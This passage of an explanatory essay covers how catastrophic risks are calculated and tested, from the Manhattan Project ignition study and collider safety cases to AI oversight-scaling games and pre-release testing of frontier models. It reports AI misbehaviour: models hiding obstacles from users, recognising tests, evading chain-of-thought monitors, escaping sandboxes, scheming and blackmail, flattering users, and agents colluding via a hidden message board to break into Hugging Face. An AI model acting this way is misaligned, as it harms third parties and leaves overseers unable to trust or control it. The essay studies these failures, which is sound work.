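Others did that work over the following decades. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe argued separately that the hydrogen in seawater could not explode, because even at 20 million degrees ordinary hydrogen fuses too slowly by a factor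 of at least 10¹⁷. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at Livermore calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as Earth's oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

People often attach a probability to this story. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The 1946 report contains no such probability. A safety factor compares two amounts of energy, and converting it into odds requires estimating how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

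### Evidence from cosmic rays

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island started up, a letter to *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal side of such disputes. It was harder to dismiss the risk from strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could pull in nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

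*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* first gives theoretical reasons not to worry. Collisions between heavy nuclei are a poor way to make strangelets, and any strangelet small enough to be produced this way would probably not be stable enough to do harm. The paper then adds evidence that depends much less on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the surface of the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

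The comparison with the Moon is imperfect. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, the debris flies on at high speed, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which is more likely to react with its surroundings. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how Arnon Dar and colleagues dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets produced there would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. From the rate at which stars explode, Dar and colleagues concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

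RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets are safe, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Their estimate was even more reassuring than the earlier one, but RHIC had been operating on a flawed argument that its expert reviewers had accepted.

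The cosmic-ray argument was central to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The laboratory safety group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) points out that some cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined black holes in more detail, with three successive arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, so Earth would already have trapped those made by cosmic rays, and it has come to no harm. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, they would either take longer to consume Earth than the planet will last anyway, or consume dense stars so fast that the old ones astronomers observe would no longer exist.

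### A prediction that failed

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

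Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the usual explanation, that the designers underestimated how much their new lithium fuel would contribute to the explosion. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which was known to yield tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most accounts say the designers overlooked that the rest, lithium-7, also yields tritium when fast neutrons hit it. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their main example of a calculation that failed because its model left something out.

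That explanation is apparently wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at their own laboratory, Los Alamos, show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. Colleagues at Livermore checked this at their request and got similar results. Lithium-7 was poorly understood in 1954, and a paper published on the day of the test put one route to tritium at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. But correcting the value does not double the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error somewhere else, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason may never be known.

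This makes Bravo a more worrying example, because later designers could add a missing reaction to their checklists but can't add an unknown cause. It also took 70 years for anyone to publish a correction to a plausible story about one of the most closely studied weapons accidents. An error as large as Bravo's, in the unsafe direction, would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who deliberately chose pessimistic values, while Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield.

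### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues put the missing part back:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) · P(unsound)

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The total is then

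10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly help to make the report's own number smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. With 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of one in a billion, the total in this example would still be one in a million.

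One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers got the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps, and if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

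Such errors can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, a mistake that a second person could have found by checking. Checking would not have caught Lord Kelvin's error when he estimated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside.

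The formula depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in a proof that the LHC is safe does not make the LHC dangerous. Someone who thinks new colliders are extremely unlikely to destroy the world, however good or bad their safety reports, could put that chance at one in a billion too, and the total in the example would drop back to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what the value should be, but reply that anyone who wants to rely on a tiny one needs an argument for it. They show that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

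This reasoning doesn't forbid every action, even though no argument is certain. For example, there is no known way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

A better response to doubt is to add arguments that could not all fail for the same reason. If three independent arguments each have a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's case partly follows this structure, because its first argument relies on theories of how black holes evaporate and its last on the observed ages of stars. But real arguments are seldom fully independent. If all three share an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being false, the chance that they fail together rises to about one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations,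 that others reach the answer from different theories, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

### Replicators obey known physics

By this standard, a runaway replicator is a good subject for calculation. The theory behind Freitas's heat limit is about as secure as any in science, but the model is less secure because estimates of the energy needed to build a kilogram of replicator differ by a factor of a thousand.

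Calculations about a particular machine could be much more reliable than calculations about all possible replicators. Runaway replication requires several abilities at once, so an engineer who can show that a factory device lacks three of them has three arguments for its safety. These arguments are fairly independent, but all three could be undermined if the factory builds a machine that differs from the design.

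Bacteria provide evidence about self-replicating machines that is similar to the cosmic-ray evidence about colliders. They have been copying themselves for billions of years under strong pressure to spread, and none has consumed the biosphere. This is reassuring about replicators made of the same materials as bacteria, but much less so about a dry, diamond-like machine, because evolution has never produced one. Molecular manufacturing is meant to make things that have not existed before, so it has less natural precedent than a collider, which repeats collisions that have already happened countless times.

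### Calculating the chance of losing control of AI

No equation connects the way an AI is trained with the goal it ends up with. Konopinski could assume the worst about nitrogen because physics limits how reactive a nucleus can be, but nobody knows of a similar limit on how far a learned goal can differ from the intended one. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy and a co-author, argues that even if we knew a superintelligence's goals, we could not reliably predict what it would do to achieve them. The article presents this as part of a demonstration that the control problem has no solution.

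That conclusion seems too strong, because we can know limits on what a system can do without predicting what it will do. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it will not move a rook diagonally. Some limits are easy to calculate. If an AI's files take up a trillion bytes, and the only cable out of the building carries a million bytes per second, copying them out over that cable takes at least eleven and a half days. But we can't learn from this calculation whether the AI would want to leave, or whether it could persuade someone to carry out a disk.

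In 2025 Tegmark and his students at MIT proposed that developers calculate the chance of losing control anyway. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this probability the "Compton constant", after the story about the bomb. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger opponent, Houdini, who is trying to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the scale that chess players use, and the Guard's chance of winning is

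P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two ratings in that particular game. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, it wins 9% of the time.

The researchers had language models play four such games against each other and measured how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability. From this they estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability:

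| Game | Houdini's task | Guard succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue for the wrong answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the hidden killer among villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

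These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose that ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and that the Guard has an 800-point advantage when both sides are equally able. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, a single check succeeds 91% of the time. Two checks with gaps of 200 points succeed 97% of the time each, or 94% together, while four checks with gaps of 100 points succeed 93% of the time together. If neither side has an advantage in the game, splitting the gap lowers the overall chance of success.

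Oversight also has to keep working. If the chance of losing control is *p* at each new generation of AI, and generations arrive at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

t½ = τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With a new generation every year, this "half-life" is about 69 years if *p* is 1%, but only 6.6 years if it is 10%.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants companies to calculate the figure too, and hopes that agreement among them would create the political will for global safety rules. The 90% is close to the Guard's failure rate in three of the four games at a gap of 400 points. But nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from its overseers, or whether the scale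 would still be meaningful at that level.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple, that the models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and that a simulated escape differs from a real one. The calculation also treats the checks in the chain as independent, but in practice a deceptive model that slipped past one check would become the judge at the next. The researchers present the games as a first step and want others to repeat the work in more realistic settings.

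Ord's formula applies to alarming estimates as well as reassuring ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the games are an adequate model of real oversight, and that if they are, the chance of losing control is 90%. Someone who would put the chance of losing control at 1% if the games are inadequate should then estimate 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19%, overall. Someone who would put it at 50% should estimate 58%. The optimist should be more worried than before, but most of the disagreement between the two remains, and it comes from beliefs that the games did not test.

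*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses the more basic objection that objective probabilities do not exist for AI, and replies that AI differs from other risks only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks routinely rely on imprecise, disputed expert judgments. That is a good reason not to wait for a precise probability before acting. The difference in degree still matters, because the *Challenger* engineers had seen the same kind of seal damaged on earlier flights, while no one has yet examined a superintelligence after a near miss.

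More elaborate mathematics doesn't remove the problem. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a contest between AI capability and human oversight. In one example, nearly all research effort eventually goes into oversight, which prevents runaway growth in capability, but oversight grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. This result follows exactly from the equations, but the paper acknowledges that treating the ratio between oversight and capability as a measure of safety is an assumption.

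For AI, the nearest equivalent of a collider safety report is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Researchers have worked out what such an argument might look like for a powerful AI that could be misaligned. It would rely on controls meant to hold even if the AI tries to defeat them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), nobody has yet demonstrated one.

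## What testing AI before release has caught, missed and caused

Nobody can calculate what a trained AI will do, so developers run it and observe its behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new procedures, but the public still learns about a new model mainly from tests. The developer collects the results in a system card, a long document it publishes with the model.

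### One model's route to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's models first train in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach, then employees use them for their own work, and finally outsiders get access. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. The employee stage matters because a badly misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer saw it. Before letting its staff use Astra more widely for programming, OpenAI evaluated the model's behavior and built Control Room, a system that monitors models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

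People inside and outside the company ran four broad kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What it takes | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | The model, often with safeguards off, and hard tasks in hacking, biology or AI research | A rating that determines how strong the safeguards must be |
| Misalignment | Situations in which the model could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions | Rates of bad behavior to compare with earlier models |
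| Expert attack | The model's safeguards, and people or programs trying to get around them | Weak points that the developer can fix |
| Outside evaluation | Early access, often to several versions of the model | A second opinion, and sometimes a fault the developer missed |

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities against two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could make known ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

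One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. An attempt succeeded if the model made the computer run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor from September. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

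OpenAI can still release a model with a high rating if it thinks the safeguards are strong enough. For Astra, it tightened the default limits on risky requests, which it says hinders some legitimate research on software flaws. As a result, Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra but gives customers less help with permitted security work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how developers look for misalignment. OpenAI tested whether Astra's predecessor respected warnings and whether it deceived users about its code. It also gave the model a broken search tool, so that the model could answer honestly only by admitting that the search had failed. To forecast how often the model would misbehave, OpenAI simulated its deployment using the kind of coding work that OpenAI employees hand over to AI.

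GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most tests of this kind, but its reports on its work were more likely to leave out obstacles it had found. For example, it might tell a programmer that a new feature is finished despite having found that part of it has never run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI released the model while still investigating the cause.

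*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes two more unwelcome results from the card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the running notes a model writes while working on a problem. Mowshowitz thinks even unchanged scores are bad news, because as models improve, the tests probably become more misleading and the models harder to keep safe.

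In the attack tests, people or programs try to get forbidden help from the model, either with prompts prepared in advance or over a longer conversation. GPT-6.2 Astra at first gave such help more easily than its predecessor, and OpenAI adjusted the boundary at which the model refuses. OpenAI also tests its own sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

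Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, got access to Astra on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Those 18 days were enough for a useful correction, described below, but not enough to observe how a model behaves over a six-month project.

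### Who decides, and on what evidence

According to OpenAI's description of its procedure, only people within OpenAI can hold back a model. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular can only report what they find. OpenAI has used this power, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards. But it also sets those standards, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and earns the revenue.

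Developers can limit a model's release instead of withholding it entirely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

The argument behind such a decision can resemble a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Anthropic reviews what has changed with each new model. The abilities of Mythos 5.2 weakened several of the claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusion that the risk is low, arguing that this conclusion had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos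 5.2*, mostly agrees, but is concerned that if each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last, a company may keep making small adjustments to an argument that is no longer convincing.

Conclusions from testing can depend heavily on interpretation, as a disagreement in November 2026 showed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's AI research. Days before the release of Mythos 5.2, the independent testing organization METR estimated that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR's analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, 32 of the refits gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not believe internal use of the new model doubled its progress. A day after the release, it said in a securities filing that it had met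 the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

Mowshowitz calls the system card's reasoning motivated and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The numbers do not quite establish that, since METR's best estimate was below 2 and was for a later, unreleased model. They do show that Anthropic had little reason to be confident it was under the threshold. Mowshowitz also says he doesn't know what test result would have changed Anthropic's mind about biological and cyber risks. A threshold is most useful when a company commits to a number in advance, because people who have spent months preparing a release can easily explain away a borderline result.

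### Government testers

Two governments have built their own testing organizations. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the Center's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. However, the testers had examined a version that was already public, so the flaws were not caught before release.

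Britain's AI Security Institute also began in 2023. Its testers look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and misalignment. They contributed to the system card for GPT-6 Astra and tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

The institute's hardest cybersecurity test took a team five months to build. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does confidential research, and the AI must obtain an encrypted administrator password. УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account of a Guardian story, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. An average attempt took 15 hours and cost about $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while earlier OpenAI models never did. The institute had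 expected the test to remain unsolved for at least several months.

The institute published guidance on evaluation gaps in October 2026, and this test has some obvious gaps. Its network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services, real users or security staff looking for intruders. The testers also switched off the public version's safeguards against hacking. These conditions make the released product look more dangerous than it is. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network was probably better defended than many real ones, and the institute thinks its results are more likely to understate what models can do than to overstate it.

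Because every new model now passes this test, the institute can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is twice or ten times as dangerous as Astra. The test can still be used to compare speed and cost, but the institute needs a harder one to compare anything else. Building the last test took longer than the roughly two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Faults found in time

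SecureBio's most important finding about Astra was that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio tested a version without classifiers, the separate programs OpenAI uses to block whatever the model fails to refuse. After SecureBio reported the finding, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

The complete product had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have got the help even without the correction. But anyone who got around the classifiers would have found almost nothing else to stop them on this task. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. A tester who looks only at the finished product can't see that a layer is missing.

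Another improvement took several versions. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. It then counted how often a model used passwords or files that lay outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these rates:

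| Model | Scenarios in which it used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The break-out rate fell sharply, from 39% to 3.1%, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still more than 50 break-outs. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models behaving better when a test seems likely.

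Outside testers have occasionally recommended against a release. In 2025 Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use it, even internally. Anthropic had separately noticed that early versions followed harmful instructions, partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training data. It corrected the training and released a later version that May. Before the release, Anthropic's testers also discovered the blackmail described earlier. Anthropic reported it in the system card and released the model anyway, presumably because the test situation was so artificial.

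### The update that flattered its users

Testers can also notice a fault without stopping it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it agreed with nearly everything they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

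The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks and scored well on standard tests. In an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new version thought its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release procedure had no test for flattery, so the experts had no test result to weigh against the favorable ones. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

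One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. This would also explain why the A/B test didn't help. The test measured whether users liked the model, and training had just pushed the model toward being liked, so flattery improved its score. The tuberculosis ministry would have the same problem if it judged its system by the number of cases in the database.

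OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence is a few testers' impressions. That should help when experienced testers sense that something is wrong, but not when a fault goes unnoticed. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to see once hundreds of millions of people were using it, and OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. If an AI acted on a hidden goal, nobody might suspect it, and it might be harder to withdraw.

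### Tests that did harm themselves

In the summer of 2026, testing caused the kind of incident it is meant to prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes, entered parts of the company's research network, and then reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident, which mostly involved a research model that the company had never intended to release.

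The trouble started in training. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, and some also reached the internet. OpenAI had several opportunities to realize how serious this was:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
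| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity puts the service out of action, and OpenAI repairs it, wiping the message board |
| July 8 | With evaluations running again, agents create a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
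| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the runs and connect its agents to the intrusion |

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports the June alert. None of the early signs looked like a catastrophe, and a message board would have been an odd reason to shut down an expensive evaluation. The managers who dealt with the breakdown in July also didn't know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. They repaired what looked like a damaged service and restarted the tests.

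The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks asks a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were extremely persistent, and when they got stuck, some looked for the answers on other companies' computers.

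Most of them had already found the answer they needed by cheating. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer, so they broke into another company to meet this supposed requirement. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Højmark and colleagues measured the same attention to graders in the laboratory, but in this case it led to an attack on a real company.

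The agents behaved differently. Some read the board, decided the activity was unethical and left. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. One hesitated because it had no permission to damage real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorization, although no person had given any. Testing a single agent might have shown this reluctance but not how easily another agent could overcome it.

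The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company, and gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. This was a minor accident, but no person had told the agents to attack any of these companies.

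OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, because testers can learn little about how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. When the company later measured how often a model broke into surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate was over 100 times lower with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Testing may therefore be the riskiest period for a dangerous model, since it has its full abilities and the weakest safeguards.

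OpenAI could reduce the safeguards inside the model and still keep protections outside it. It already had programs that monitored the chain of thought in much of its training, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. They might have, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. And when another monitoring tool did raise the alarm on June 27, the people who responded let the evaluation continue.

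OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organization, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis runs to 91 pages, but that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. Those dates include the break-in but not the observations in May or the alert in June. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those missed warnings, which are the best evidence in this story of how the company handles tests.

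OpenAI paused some training and, at the end of August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors the chain of thought whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses an underlying cause.

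OpenAI has since modeled a test on the incident. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult ExploitGym problems along with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, to see whether the model would decline. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* six days after publication, OpenAI warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The warning applies especially to a test modeled on a famous incident, because the next accident may look different.

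Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in July and August that models under test had broken into outside systems. The agents at OpenAI found ways through existing barriers, but configuration errors are a different problem and need separate treatment. If testers believe a sandbox is sealed when it is connected to the internet, a model ordered to attack a practice target may attack a real one without getting past any barrier, and perhaps without any sign that the target is real. Better alignment may not prevent such an attack. Testers need to check their connections, preferably by having a second person try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the model is run.

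The two causes can combine, since a more capable model is more likely to find and use whatever its testers have misconfigured. Anthropic's incidents led it to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, has had similar trouble, recording 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face case. УНІАН reports that agents leaving their test environments have attacked systems at Australia's health ministry and American government websites. With so many organizations involved, it is hard to blame the problem on carelessness at one company.

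### Chernobyl was a test too

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on April 26, 1986, also began with a safety test. If the station lost its outside power, the pumps that cooled the reactor would need electricity from diesel generators, which took about a minute to reach full output. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the pumps until then. Earlier tests had failed to show that it could.

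The test plan called for running the reactor at 700 megawatts or more. An electricity grid controller asked the station to keep supplying power for several hours, so the night shift ran the test. The reactor's output then dropped almost to zero, and the operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, a level at which this type of reactor is unstable. They continued the test anyway, with some of the automatic protections disabled. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods entered the core and, because of a design flaw, briefly increased the reaction instead of stopping it. The reactor exploded within seconds. Two workers died that night or soon after, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

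The people in charge of the Chernobyl test and OpenAI's hacking test thought of them as routine. The planners at Chernobyl saw their test mainly as an electrical experiment and gave little thought to what it might do to the reactor. OpenAI's staff treated theirs as a measurement and gave too little thought to the network around it. In both cases, people weakened protections to run the test and kept going after conditions no longer matched the plan.

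The missing protections only partly explain the Chernobyl accident. A 1992 review by an international advisory group put much more weight on the reactor's design than an earlier report had, and found that disconnecting the emergency cooling system had not affected the outcome. The operators did not know that their shutdown button could make things worse. Similarly, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it was secure, but it had flaws that nobody knew about until the agents used them.

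The break-in at Hugging Face differed from Chernobyl in the scale of the damage and the time available to respond. OpenAI could still limit the harm by stopping its runs eight days after the break-in began, whereas at Chernobyl it was too late to stop the accident after a few seconds. A test of a free-living replicator or a hostile superintelligence could be more like Chernobyl, so people who assume the containment is flawed would need to examine it before the test begins.

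Testing helps only if someone acts on the findings. Engineers at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania saw the dangerous effect of the control rods during tests in 1983. The reactor's designers told other stations about it and promised changes, but had still not made them three years later.

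## Why a clean test record proves little about rare disasters

The Ignalina engineers found a fault, and the designers were slow to correct it. A test that finds no fault is harder to act on. Developers whose system passes every test have learned that it doesn't fail often, but they need to know far more to rule out a disaster that must never happen even once.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. So after *n* clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that

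failure rate < 3/n

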